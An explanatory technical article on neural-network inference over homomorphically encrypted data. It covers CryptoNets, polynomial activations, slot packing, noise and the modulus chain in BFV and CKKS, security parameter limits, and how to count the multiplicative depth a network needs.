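# Neural network inference with leveled homomorphic encryption: depth limits, polynomial activations, and CryptoNets and its successors

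## Running a neural network on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted values without decrypting them. A server can use it to run a trained neural network on data it cannot read. The server receives the data as encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the client can decrypt.

The schemes behind most of this work can only add encrypted numbers, multiply them and shift their positions. A *leveled* scheme also limits the number of multiplications in a row, and its user sets that limit in advance. Ordinary neural networks use functions that additions and multiplications cannot compute exactly, so researchers replace those functions with polynomials and adapt the network to them. *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) showed that a small network altered in this way could classify encrypted handwritten digits with 99% accuracy.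 By the end of 2026, researchers had run deep image classifiers and language models on encrypted data.

### One query from encryption to decryption

*Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a dentist who wants a cloud service to classify an X-ray of a suspect tooth. The dentist is the client and holds the private data and a secret key, while the cloud service is the server and holds a trained model that its owner would rather rent out than give away. The arrangement has not changed much since. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes it for a clinician who wants a language model to summarize a patient's history.

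The dentist's computer generates a secret key, which never leaves the office, and a public key, which the server needs for its computation. It then turns the X-ray into a list of brightness values, the plaintext, and encrypts them into one or more *ciphertexts*. Encryption mixes in fresh randomness each time, so the server cannot tell when the same X-ray is sent twice.

The server then applies its network to the ciphertexts, layer by layer. Its own weights can stay ordinary readable numbers, since it already knows them. What makes this possible is a pair of operations on ciphertexts, usually written ⊕ and ⊗, that mirror addition and multiplication of the contents. If $E$ is encryption and $D$ is decryption, then

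$$D(E(a) \oplus E(b)) = a + b, \qquad D(E(a) \otimes E(b)) = a \times b.$$

Neither operation uses the secret key. After the last layer, the server holds an encrypted prediction, which it cannot read either. It sends the prediction back to the dentist's computer, which decrypts it.

A server could satisfy those two equations by returning the original ciphertexts with a description of the network, leaving the client to decrypt the data and run the network itself. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* rules this out by requiring that the answer be no larger and no harder to decrypt than a freshly encrypted value, however complicated the computation.

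Gentry also describes a toy version, due to van Dijk and coauthors, that uses only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the client picks a small number that is odd for 1 and even for 0, then adds a random multiple of 101. So 1 might become 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, and 0 might become 4 + 5 × 101 = 509. To decrypt, the client divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. The server can add or multiply the two ciphertexts without knowing the key. Adding them gives 1,219, whose remainder is 7. This is odd, so the result decrypts to 1, which equals 1 + 0. Multiplying them gives 361,390, whose remainder is 12. This is even, so the result decrypts to 0, which equals 1 × 0.

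These numbers are far too small to be secure, and the schemes in use work with long polynomials instead of single integers. But the toy example shares their main weakness, a remainder that grows with multiplication. This remainder is called the *noise*. Here, remainders of 3 and 4 grew to 12 after one multiplication, and once the noise exceeds half the key, decryption gives wrong answers.

### What a network layer computes

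A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs,

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k + b,$$

where training has set the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. It then applies a nonlinear function, the *activation*, to $z$. The activation cannot simply be left out, because weighted sums of weighted sums are still weighted sums, and a hundred layers without activations could do no more than one.

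Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the picture. They also use pooling, which shrinks the picture by replacing each group of neighboring values with its average (mean pooling) or its largest value (max pooling).

| Step | Formula | Can additions and multiplications express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, including convolution | $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k + b$ | Yes |
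| Mean pooling | $(x_1 + \dots + x_k)/k$ | Yes, as a sum times the constant $1/k$ |
| ReLU activation | $\max(0, z)$ | No |
| Sigmoid activation | $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ | No |
| Max pooling | $\max(x_1, \dots, x_k)$ | No |

The last three rows hold because any fixed sequence of additions and multiplications computes a polynomial. ReLU, the most common activation, is not a polynomial because it is zero for every negative input, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere has only finitely many zeros. The sigmoid is not a polynomial either, because it always stays between 0 and 1, and every non-constant polynomial is unbounded. Max pooling has the same problem as ReLU, since the larger of $a$ and $b$ equals $b + \max(0, a-b)$. Language models also use nonlinear steps such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. Lim and colleagues note that these too need polynomial approximations.

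An ordinary program computes ReLU by branching on the sign of $z$, but the server cannot see the sign of an encrypted number. It can still compute ReLU if the client encrypts every number bit by bit. For bits, "x and y" is the product $xy$ and "not x" is $1 - x$, and circuits of these gates can compute any function. However, multiplying two numbers then requires a long circuit of encrypted gates. Xie and colleagues therefore worked with encrypted integers, which make weighted sums fast to compute but require another way to handle the activation.

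### Slots, rotations and a toy dot product

The ciphertexts in these schemes are large, and storing a single number in each would waste most of the space. Smart and Vercauteren (2011), in *Fully Homomorphic SIMD Operations*, developed a way to pack many values into one ciphertext, each in its own position, called a *slot*. One encrypted addition or multiplication combines all the matching slots of two ciphertexts at once. Kun (2024), in *Packing Matrix-Vector Multiplication in FHE*, treats 4,096 slots as typical.

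A weighted sum adds values from different slots, but slot-by-slot arithmetic can only combine values in the same slot. *Rotation* solves this by shifting all the values in a ciphertext by a chosen number of places, with those that pass one end wrapping around to the other. Gentry, Halevi and Smart, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Polylog Overhead*, compare it to turning the dial on a safe. Kun ranks multiplication as requiring a lot of computation, rotation a moderate amount and addition little.

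Take an encrypted input (3, 1, 4, 2) and a unit with weights (2, 5, 1, 3). The weighted sum, also called the dot product, is 6 + 5 + 4 + 6 = 21. The server gets there as follows:

| Step | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted input | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Multiply by the weights | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Add a copy rotated by one place | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Add a copy rotated by two places | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

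Each rotation doubles the number of terms in every partial sum, so a vector of $k$ values needs one multiplication and $\log_2 k$ rotations when $k$ is a power of two. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, padded with zeros from 784 values to 1,024, takes ten rotations.

Repeating this procedure for each unit in a layer is clumsy, because every answer ends up in its own ciphertext, copied into all the slots. To collect the answers, the server must multiply each ciphertext by a mask with a 1 in one slot and 0s elsewhere, then add the results. For $n$ units with $n$ inputs, Kun counts $2n$ multiplications and $n\log_2 n$ rotations, with two multiplications in a row. In the diagonal method, which Kun credits to Halevi and Shoup, the server reads the weights along the diagonals of the weight matrix instead of along its rows. It multiplies each diagonal by a rotated copy of the input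 and adds the products, so that each unit's sum accumulates in its own slot. This takes $n$ multiplications and $n$ rotations, with only one multiplication in a row. With 1,024 units, the rotations drop from 10,240 to 1,024. The choice of what goes in which slot is called *packing*, and it can affect speed as much as the choice of network.

Packing also determines whether the client gets low *latency* (the time one answer takes) or high *throughput* (the number of answers per hour when many inputs are processed together). CryptoNets packed for throughput. It gave each pixel position its own ciphertext and filled the slots with that pixel from thousands of different images, so that slot 1 of every ciphertext belonged to the first image and slot 2 to the second. The values to be summed are already in matching slots, so no rotations are needed. *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (Brutzkus,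 Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, 2019) reports that CryptoNets makes about 59,000 predictions an hour with a latency of 205 seconds. This throughput is useful to a hospital with thousands of scans, but a dentist with one scan still waits the full 205 seconds and leaves the other slots unused. In the basic scheme, other clients can't fill those slots, because everything in a ciphertext is encrypted under one key.

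### From privacy homomorphisms to Crypto-Nets

The idea of computing on encrypted data is almost as old as public-key cryptography. In *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978) imagined a small loan company that keeps its records on a rented, time-shared computer but does not trust the programmers who run it. The company could buy its own computer, fetch the encrypted records and process them at the office, or persuade the rented computer's owner to add a secure area to the processor where data would briefly be decrypted. It could also use a "privacy homomorphism", which would let the rented computer work on the encrypted records directly. Local computation and secure hardware are still two of the main alternatives to homomorphic encryption that Lim and colleagues discuss for language models, along with protocols in which several parties compute jointly.

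Rivest and colleagues also found a limit that bears on ReLU. No scheme is secure if the untrusted computer can encrypt numbers of its choice and test whether one encrypted value is smaller than another. A dishonest programmer can encrypt 1, double it repeatedly until the result exceeds the secret value, and then find the value by binary search. Finding a loan of $5,000 would take fewer than thirty comparisons. This attack requires the computer to see the outcome of each comparison. An encrypted outcome reveals nothing, but the server then has to build the comparison from the operations the scheme offers, and it cannot use the outcome to decide what to do next.

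Their sample schemes were meant only to make the idea plausible, and Rivest said in the published discussion that none of them was very satisfactory. In *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, Brickell and Yacobi later broke four of them, two using only the ciphertexts. For three decades, secure schemes either handled one operation well, usually addition, or allowed both addition and multiplication with severe restrictions. A scheme by Boneh, Goh and Nissim, for example, could evaluate quadratic formulas but nothing of higher degree.

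*Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (Gentry, 2009) gave the first construction for arbitrary computations on encrypted data. It began with a scheme that could evaluate only shallow circuits before noise ruined the result, then added *bootstrapping*, an encrypted procedure that reduces the noise in a ciphertext so that computation can continue. The paper also defined leveled schemes, a family in which the scheme for depth $d$ handles every circuit of depth at most $d$ and its computational complexity grows only polynomially with $d$. Gentry's leveled schemes still needed bootstrapping at every step. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption without Bootstrapping* (Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan, 2011) removed that need for users who know a computation's depth beforehand and can choose parameters to match. This is the case for a trained neural network, because its number of layers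 is fixed.

Even so, early work on encrypted machine learning used simple models. Graepel, Lauter and Naehrig had recommended linear classifiers and other low-degree models. Orlandi and colleagues had proposed a protocol for neural networks in 2007, but it sent the input of every activation function back to the client, who decrypted it, applied the function and re-encrypted the result. Xie and colleagues objected that this was slow, burdened the client and leaked information about the model. They wanted the client to send one message and receive one reply.

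Their main result rests on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which says that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. ReLU, sigmoid and max pooling are all continuous, so a network $N$ built from them is a continuous function of its input. If the inputs come from a closed and bounded region $X$, then for every error $\epsilon > 0$ some polynomial $P$ satisfies

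$$\sup_{x \in X} \lVert N(x) - P(x) \rVert < \epsilon.$$

The server can replace each addition and multiplication in $P$ with its encrypted counterpart, and the decrypted answer will be within $\epsilon$ of the original network's output. Xie and colleagues proved similar statements for training on encrypted data.

The proof establishes that a suitable polynomial exists, but it doesn't cover inputs outside $X$ or bound the polynomial's degree, which largely determines how much computation is needed. Xie and colleagues acknowledged the problem with the degree. If each of $l$ layers uses a polynomial of degree $d$, the whole network has degree $d^l$. With $d = 3$, five layers give degree 243, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. They suggested keeping $d$ small with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard tool of approximation theory. To keep $l$ small, they suggested training a shallow, wide network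 to imitate a deep one, against the trend of the time. They thought training on encrypted data was practical only for small datasets or simple models, because the degree then also grows with the number of training steps.

The paper was theoretical. It reported no encrypted network, accuracy or running time, and its conclusion only conjectured that encrypted inference "may be feasible" for medical and financial uses. Three of its six authors, Gilad-Bachrach, Lauter and Naehrig, also co-wrote CryptoNets, which tested the conjecture.

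## Why encrypted multiplications run out

A leveled scheme limits how many multiplications can be done in a row, so a high-degree polynomial can be impossible to compute as well as slow. The limit applies to the longest chain of multiplications, called the *multiplicative depth*, rather than to the total number. *Homomorphic Encryption Standard* (Albrecht, Chase and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, which contains two multiplications but has a depth of 1 because neither product depends on the other. The product $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ has a depth of 2.

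Leveled networks mostly use one of two schemes. BFV (Brakerski, Fan and Vercauteren) computes exactly with integers, and CKKS (Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song) computes approximately with real numbers. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) call CKKS the de facto standard for private neural network inference. Both schemes rest on the same hard problem, but they run out of multiplications in different ways.

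### Hiding a message behind noise

The hard problem is to solve equations that contain small errors. Take two secret numbers, $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 5$, and publish two equations about them:

$$3s_1 + 5s_2 = 31, \qquad 2s_1 + 7s_2 = 39.$$

Anyone can solve these with school algebra. Shifting each right-hand side by 1, to 32 and 38, changes the solutions to about 3.09 and 4.55, which round to 3 and 5, so the first secret comes out wrong. An attacker with many such equations could still average the errors away. To prevent this, the schemes do all their arithmetic modulo a large number $Q$, the *ciphertext modulus*, so that every sum wraps around and its original size is lost. Recovering the secrets from these equations is called the *learning with errors* problem, and nobody knows a fast way to do it with a thousand or more unknowns.

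*Ring* learning with errors is a more efficient version that replaces the numbers with polynomials. Each polynomial has $N$ coefficients, where $N$ is a power of two called the *ring dimension*, and the rule $x^N = -1$ reduces longer products to that length. One equation between polynomials replaces $N$ equations between numbers. The client picks a secret polynomial $s$, whose coefficients are usually −1, 0 or 1, and an error polynomial $e$, whose coefficients have a standard deviation of about 3.2. It also picks a polynomial $a$ with random coefficients modulo $Q$. The security of both schemes depends on the assumption that nobody can distinguish the pair $(a,\ as + e)$ from two random polynomials.

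Because $as + e$ looks random, it can mask a message $m$. A ciphertext is a pair of polynomials

$$c_0 = -as + e + m, \qquad c_1 = a,$$

and the client, who knows $s$, removes the mask by computing

$$c_0 + c_1 s = m + e \pmod Q.$$

The leftover $e$ is the noise. Both schemes enlarge the data before encrypting it to keep the noise from damaging it. BFV multiplies each integer by roughly $Q/t$, where $t$ is the *plaintext modulus*, the size of the range of allowed integers. CKKS multiplies each real number by a *scale* $\Delta$, rounds the result to an integer and treats the noise as another rounding error.

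Adding two ciphertexts adds their noise. A thousand additions make it at most a thousand times larger, which is about 10 bits. Multiplication is far worse:

$$(m_1 + e_1)(m_2 + e_2) = m_1m_2 + m_1e_2 + m_2e_1 + e_1e_2.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the enlarged messages, so the two middle terms multiply small errors by very large numbers. Both schemes then divide the product to bring it back to its proper size, but they differ in what that division uses up.

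### Removing the third part of a product

Multiplication also makes ciphertexts longer. The product of two pairs is

$$(c_0 + c_1s)(c_0' + c_1's) = d_0 + d_1s + d_2s^2,$$

with $d_0 = c_0c_0'$, $d_1 = c_0c_1' + c_1c_0'$ and $d_2 = c_1c_1'$. It has three parts instead of two, and decrypting it takes $s^2$ as well as $s$. If the server simply carried on, a polynomial of degree $d$ would produce a ciphertext with $d + 1$ parts, as Albrecht and colleagues point out. Five squarings in a row, which compute $x^{32}$, would leave 33 parts.

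*Relinearization* turns the three parts back into two. The client gives the server an evaluation key, which is an encryption of $s^2$ under $s$. The server multiplies $d_2$ by this key to get an ordinary two-part encryption of $d_2s^2$, then adds that to $d_0$ and $d_1$. This is one use of *key switching*, a general procedure for converting a ciphertext from one key to another. *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) notes that relinearization requires a further assumption, called weak circular security, that publishing material about the key, encrypted under that same key, reveals nothing.

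Relinearizing directly in this way would destroy the message, because the coefficients of $d_2$ can be nearly as large as $Q$ and the multiplication would enlarge the evaluation key's noise by the same factor. The tutorial describes two remedies for BFV. The server can split $d_2$ into base-$T$ digits and use a separate piece of the key for each, so that it multiplies the noise only by numbers smaller than $T$. A larger $T$ makes the keys smaller but adds more noise, according to *Fast Arithmetic Hardware Library For RLWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2020). Alternatively, the client can prepare the key with a larger modulus, $PQ$, and the server can divide the result by $P$, which reduces the added noise by a factor of $P$.

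CKKS libraries commonly combine the two remedies. The extra factor $P$ provides no levels, but it counts toward the security limit because the server receives keys with modulus $PQ$. The keys are also large. *HE-PIM* (Gupta, Kabra and colleagues, 2026) puts this kind of auxiliary data at 10 to 100 MB, too much for a processor's local caches.

Rotation needs key switching too, because shifting the slots also changes the key that decrypts them. Nozaki, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Dataflow-Oriented Classification and Performance Analysis of GPU-Accelerated Homomorphic Encryption*, attribute about 70% of CKKS running time to key switching. *FIDESlib* (2025), which introduces a library for running CKKS on graphics cards, reports timings for operations with and without it. With $N = 65{,}536$ and 29 levels, one processor thread took 8 milliseconds to add two ciphertexts and 10 to multiply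 a ciphertext by unencrypted numbers, neither of which needs key switching. The same thread took 371 milliseconds to rotate a ciphertext and 406 to multiply two ciphertexts together. On a high-end graphics card, rotation and ciphertext multiplication each took about 1.1 milliseconds. Rotation is therefore much closer in running time to a full multiplication than Kun's ranking implies.

### Two limits in BFV

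When the client removes the mask from a BFV ciphertext, it finds

$$Wm + e, \qquad W = \lfloor Q/t \rfloor.$$

Decryption divides by $W$ and rounds to the nearest integer. This gives the right answer only while the noise stays below $W/2$, or roughly $Q/(2t)$.

Take $Q = 10{,}000$ and $t = 10$, so that $W$ is 1,000 and the noise has to stay below 500. An encryption of 3 might contain 3,020, and an encryption of 2 might contain 2,010. The server multiplies them and scales the product by $t/Q$, which is 1/1,000 here:

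$$\frac{3{,}020 \times 2{,}010}{1{,}000} = 6{,}070.2.$$

This rounds to 6,070, which is an encryption of 6 with noise of 70. Almost all the noise comes from multiplying each message by the other's error (3 × 10 + 2 × 20). The product of the two errors adds only 0.2.

Noise grows faster in the real scheme because the server multiplies before it reduces anything modulo $Q$. Before that reduction, $c_0 + c_1s$ equals $Wm + e + IQ$ for some integer $I$. After the division, the multiples of $Q$ leave terms of size $t(I_1e_2 + I_2e_1)$, and *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020), a survey, identifies $I_1e_2 + I_2e_1$ as the dominant source of BFV noise. Each multiplication therefore enlarges the noise by a roughly constant factor instead of squaring it, which adds about the same number of bits each time. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic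 Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, 2024) lists sample settings with $N = 16{,}384$, $t = 65{,}537$ and a 360-bit $Q$, which allow ten multiplications in a row, or about 34 bits of room for each.

The integers can also outgrow their range. BFV computes modulo $t$, so with $t = 65{,}537$ a slot can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,768. If a slot holds 15 and the server squares it twice, the first result is 225, but the second should be 50,625, which is out of range. The client instead decrypts 50,625 − 65,537 = −14,912. This can happen even when the noise is far below its limit, so decryption can succeed and still return the wrong number.

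Neural networks run into this limit quickly because their weights are fractions. To use a weight of 0.37, the server has to store it as 37 and keep track that the result is 100 times too large. The next layer multiplies by another 100, and a squaring step squares the accumulated factor. A larger $t$ makes room for these numbers, but it lowers the noise limit of $Q/(2t)$ and makes the noise grow faster, since $t$ appears in the dominant terms. With 20 more bits in $t$, every multiplication uses roughly 20 more bits of $Q$.

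### Rescaling and the modulus chain in CKKS

CKKS keeps its numbers from growing by dropping their lowest digits. With a scale of $\Delta = 1{,}000$, the client encodes 1.5 as 1,500 and 2 as 2,000. If encryption adds noise of 3 and −2, the ciphertexts contain 1,503 and 1,998, and their product is 3,002,994, whose scale is $\Delta^2$, or a million. The server divides the product by 1,000 to return to the original scale and gets about 3,003, which the client reads as 3.003. The exact answer is 3, and the difference is treated in CKKS as approximation error.

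This division is called *rescaling*. It has a lasting cost because the server can only divide by a factor of the modulus. The designers therefore build $Q$ as a product of primes,

$$Q = q_0 \times q_1 \times \dots \times q_L,$$

where $q_1$ to $q_L$ are all close to $\Delta$. To rescale, the server divides the ciphertext by the last prime in this chain and drops that prime from the modulus. Each prime it can drop is one *level*.

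Suppose the chain has a 60-bit base prime $q_0$ and five 45-bit primes, with $\Delta = 2^{45}$. The full modulus has 60 + 5 × 45 = 285 bits. If a slot holds 1.1 and the server keeps squaring it, the chain shrinks as follows:

| Squarings done | Value in the slot | Scale before rescaling | $Q$ after rescaling | Levels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | – | 285 bits | 5 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 90 bits | 240 bits | 4 |
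| 2 | 1.4641 | 90 bits | 195 bits | 3 |
| 3 | 2.1436 | 90 bits | 150 bits | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5950 | 90 bits | 105 bits | 1 |
| 5 | 21.1138 | 90 bits | 60 bits | 0 |

After the fifth squaring, only the 60-bit base prime remains. The stored number still fits because it takes up 50 bits, 45 for the scale and 5 for the value 21. A sixth squaring would produce a number with a 90-bit scale, which would not fit, and the server would have no prime left to divide by. The server can still add and rotate, but it cannot multiply again unless it uses bootstrapping to restore the levels.

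The base prime is larger than the others to leave room for the whole-number part of the result. The extra 15 bits, one of which holds the sign, allow values up to about 16,000. Larger values wrap around, much as BFV integers do.

In CKKS, multiplying by unencrypted weights also uses up a level, because the server encodes the weights with the same scale $\Delta$. A network's weighted sums therefore use up levels as its activations do, even though they need no relinearization. After multiplying two ciphertexts, the server can rescale and relinearize in either order. Rescaling first leaves a smaller modulus, which makes relinearization faster, according to *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025).

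Rescaling uses up a lot of the modulus, but computing without it would use far more. Each squaring would double the number of bits in the scale, from 45 to 90, 180, 360, 720 and 1,440 after five squarings, compared with 285 bits for the whole chain above. *SoK* (2021), a survey of compilers for homomorphic encryption, describes similar growth in the noise, from $e$ to $e^{2^\ell}$ after $\ell$ multiplications without rescaling. With rescaling, the length of $Q$ in bits grows only in proportion to the depth.

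Smaller primes would fit more levels into the same $Q$ but reduce precision. In one of the CKKS examples that Bossuat and colleagues list, a 38-bit scale leaves about 22 bits of precision because errors take up the other 16. If the errors stayed the same size, a 30-bit scale would leave about 14 bits.

In CKKS, the noise is part of the decrypted answer. It builds up with each multiplication, because rescaling shrinks the message along with the noise, but there is no sharp threshold at which it ruins decryption. In the encrypted networks that Kern and colleagues tested, the largest encryption error was around $10^{-9}$ for a small credit-scoring network of depth 21 and around $10^{-4}$ for image classifiers of depth 62 to 66. The larger error is still harmless when the outputs range from about −15 to 20.

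| | BFV | CKKS |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Integers modulo $t$ | Approximate real numbers |
| After each multiplication | Noise grows and $Q$ stays the same | $Q$ loses one prime |
| Multiplication ends when | Noise reaches about $Q/(2t)$ | No prime is left to drop |
| Other ways to get a wrong answer | Integers wrap around $t$ | Values outgrow the modulus, or errors build up |

### Why a larger modulus is expensive

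In both schemes, a larger $Q$ allows more multiplications but weakens the encryption. The errors keep their standard deviation of about 3.2, so they become smaller relative to $Q$, and the equations get closer to error-free ones, which are easy to solve. The main known attacks search for unusually short vectors in a high-dimensional grid called a lattice, and a smaller relative error makes the target vector easier to find. Larger errors would restore the security but use up the extra room for errors to grow that the larger $Q$ provides. Designers therefore increase $N$ instead, which adds unknowns to the equations.

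After a 2017 workshop at Microsoft, Albrecht and colleagues worked out how large the modulus can safely be for each $N$. Their document is a set of guidelines and "not a formal standard", according to the group's *Security Guidelines* page. Bossuat and colleagues updated the limits in 2024, using newer estimates of attack speed, and added two larger values of $N$. The limits below are for 128-bit security, meaning the best known attack should take at least as much work as trying $2^{128}$ keys. They apply to secrets with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 and to attackers without a quantum computer.

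| $N$ | Largest modulus, 2018 | Largest modulus, 2024 | 45-bit levels that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 109 bits | 106 bits | 0 |
| 8,192 | 218 bits | 214 bits | 2 |
| 16,384 | 438 bits | 430 bits | 6 |
| 32,768 | 881 bits | 868 bits | 16 |
| 65,536 | – | 1,747 bits | 36 |
| 131,072 | – | 3,523 bits | 75 |

The last column follows from the 2024 limits if 60 bits go to the base prime and another 60 to a small key-switching factor $P$. Libraries often use a larger $P$, which leaves fewer levels.

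The update lowered the limits in the table by less than 3%. The choice of attack model matters more. The 2018 document also includes a more cautious model, which lowers the limit for $N = 32{,}768$ from 881 bits to 706, a difference of almost four 45-bit levels. The security level matters even more, since requiring 256-bit security cuts the 2024 limit for the same $N$ from 868 bits to 462.

The limit roughly doubles when $N$ doubles, so a computation that is twice as deep needs about twice the $N$ and twice the primes. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials with $N$ coefficients each, and each coefficient takes one machine word per prime in the chain. Each ciphertext therefore becomes about four times larger. The server has to process the extra data in every operation, and it has to perform more operations in sequence.

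Four of the networks that Kern and colleagues ran on a laptop-class processor show the effect:

| Network | Depth | $N$ | $QP$ | 2024 limit | Fresh ciphertext | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity forecast, one layer of 64 units | 12 | $2^{15}$ | 781 bits | 868 bits | 7 MB | 0.5 s |
| Credit scoring, layers of 64 and 32 units | 21 | $2^{16}$ | 1,306 bits | 1,747 bits | 23 MB | 1 s |
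| Handwritten digits, four layers of 256 units | 49 | $2^{17}$ | 2,746 bits | 3,523 bits | 105 MB | 39 s |
| Handwritten digits, six layers of 256 units | 72 | $2^{17}$ | 3,841 bits | 3,523 bits | 153 MB | 74 s |

The ciphertext sizes were calculated by assuming eight bytes per coefficient and a number of primes equal to the depth plus one. The ciphertext at depth 49 is about fifteen times as large as at depth 12, although the depth is only about four times as great. The running times do not isolate the effect of depth, because the deeper networks are also larger and use polynomials of higher degree.

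The network of depth 72 exceeds the limit for $N = 2^{17}$, and Kern and colleagues mark its security as slightly below 128 bits. The key-switching factor $P$ seems to be responsible. All four totals fit a chain with a single 60-bit prime plus one 45-bit prime for each level, with the remaining bits going to $P$. If the chain has this form, $Q$ alone is within the limit at depth 72, with 3,300 bits, but $P$ adds about 540 more.

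The same pattern appears in a fifth network, of depth 34, whose $Q$ would have about 1,590 bits. With a small $P$, that would fit within the 1,747-bit limit for $N = 2^{16}$, but a $P$ of about 840 bits brings the total to 2,431, so the network runs at $N = 2^{17}$. The server can use a smaller $P$ if it splits ciphertexts into more digits during key switching, but Bossuat and colleagues note that this enlarges the evaluation keys and slows key switching.

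Large ciphertexts can also require more working data than a processor's cache can hold. Nozaki and colleagues calculate that one method of key switching on graphics cards needs about 5 MB of working data with $N = 2^{15}$ and 10 levels, and about 100 MB with $N = 2^{16}$, 50 levels and twice as many digits. The cache on an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip, holds 40 MB, so the larger computation has to keep fetching data from slower memory.

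Operations get faster as the server uses up levels, because each dropped prime leaves less data to process. In the *FIDESlib* tests, the time for a multiplication by unencrypted numbers followed by a rescaling was nearly proportional to the number of primes remaining. The first layers of a deep network therefore take the most time for their size. A larger $N$ also provides more slots, up to $N/2$ real numbers in CKKS, so a server with enough inputs to fill them can offset some of the extra computation time by processing more inputs at once.

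Because $N$ must be a power of two, the resources needed increase in jumps. A network that needs a 1,748-bit modulus has to use the same $N$ as one that needs 3,523 bits, so removing one level can halve $N$.

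## Counting the levels a network needs

One extra level can force $N$ to double, so designers work out a network's depth before they encrypt anything. They follow the computation from input to output. The encrypted input has depth 0, and each multiplication produces a result one level deeper than the deeper of its two factors. Additions and rotations add no depth. The final output's depth is normally the number of levels a CKKS modulus chain has to provide.

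### Degree and depth

Multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees, so one multiplication can at most double the degree. A computation of depth $k$ therefore has degree at most $2^k$, and a polynomial of degree $d$ needs at least $\log_2 d$ levels. A poor order of multiplication can use far more levels. For example, starting from $x$ and multiplying by $x$ seven times gives $x^8$ at depth 7, while squaring three times gives it at depth 3. A deep network's degree can be far larger than the number of levels it needs. Twenty layers of cubic activations have a combined degree of about 3.5 billion, but each cubic takes two levels, so all twenty take 40.

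Coefficients complicate the count slightly. Take the degree-7 polynomial

$$p(x) = 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.3x^2 + 0.4x^3 + 0.5x^4 + 0.6x^5 + 0.7x^6 + 0.8x^7.$$

Horner's rule, the standard method on an ordinary computer, takes out one factor of $x$ at a time:

$$p(x) = 0.1 + x(0.2 + x(0.3 + x(0.4 + x(0.5 + x(0.6 + x(0.7 + 0.8x)))))).$$

A balanced scheme splits the polynomial in half, then splits the halves:

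$$p(x) = (0.1 + 0.2x) + x^2(0.3 + 0.4x) + x^4\left[(0.5 + 0.6x) + x^2(0.7 + 0.8x)\right].$$

With $x = 2$, both arrive at 179.3:

| Level | Horner's rule | Balanced scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.3 | $x^2$ = 4, and the four brackets: 0.5, 1.1, 1.7, 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 + 2 × 2.3 = 5.2 | $x^4$ = 16, 0.5 + 4 × 1.1 = 4.9, 1.7 + 4 × 2.3 = 10.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 + 2 × 5.2 = 10.9 | 4.9 + 16 × 10.9 = 179.3 |
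| 4 | 0.4 + 2 × 10.9 = 22.2 | |
| 5 | 0.3 + 2 × 22.2 = 44.7 | |
| 6 | 0.2 + 2 × 44.7 = 89.6 | |
| 7 | 0.1 + 2 × 89.6 = 179.3 | |

Horner's rule takes seven levels because each product needs the result of the one before. The balanced scheme takes three, the fewest possible for degree 7, and it multiplies ciphertexts together five times instead of six. Multiplying $x$ by the coefficients uses a level here, but it adds none to the total because the server squares $x$ at the same depth.

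Papers count the depth of a degree-$d$ polynomial differently. *Accurate Low-Degree Polynomial Approximation of Non-polynomial Operators for Fast Private Inference* (2024) gives it as $\lceil \log_2(d+1) \rceil$, which matches the balanced scheme. *PAPER* (Chielle, Alam and colleagues, 2025) uses $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + 1$, with the extra level for the coefficients. Both formulas give 2 levels for a quadratic and 3 for degree 4, but for degree 7 the first gives 3 and the second gives 4.

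### Baby steps and giant steps

Inference time depends on the kind of multiplication as well as on depth. In the *FIDESlib* timings, multiplying two ciphertexts took about forty times as long as multiplying one by unencrypted numbers, so replacing ciphertext multiplications with multiplications by known coefficients saves time.

The *baby-step giant-step* method does this by cutting the polynomial into $B$ blocks of $m$ coefficients each. The server first computes the small powers $x^2, x^3, \dots, x^m$, which are the baby steps. It can then compute every block as a weighted sum of those powers, without multiplying any more ciphertexts together. Finally, it computes the giant steps $x^{2m}, x^{4m}$ and so on, and uses them to join the blocks. *SPA* (2026), which approximates gated activation functions, gives an exact count for such a scheme. Without the initial squaring that its own activation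 requires, the number of ciphertext multiplications is

$$(m - 1) + (B - 1) + \max(0, \lceil \log_2 B \rceil - 1),$$

for the baby steps, the joins and the remaining giant steps.

The balanced scheme above is the case $m = 2$, $B = 4$, and the formula gives its five multiplications. Blocks of four coefficients would need only four multiplications but would take four levels instead of three, because the server would compute $x^3$ at level 2, multiply it by 0.8 at level 3, and multiply the block containing that product by $x^4$ at level 4. For large degrees $d$, the count is smallest when $m$ is close to $\sqrt{d}$, at about $2\sqrt{d}$ multiplications.

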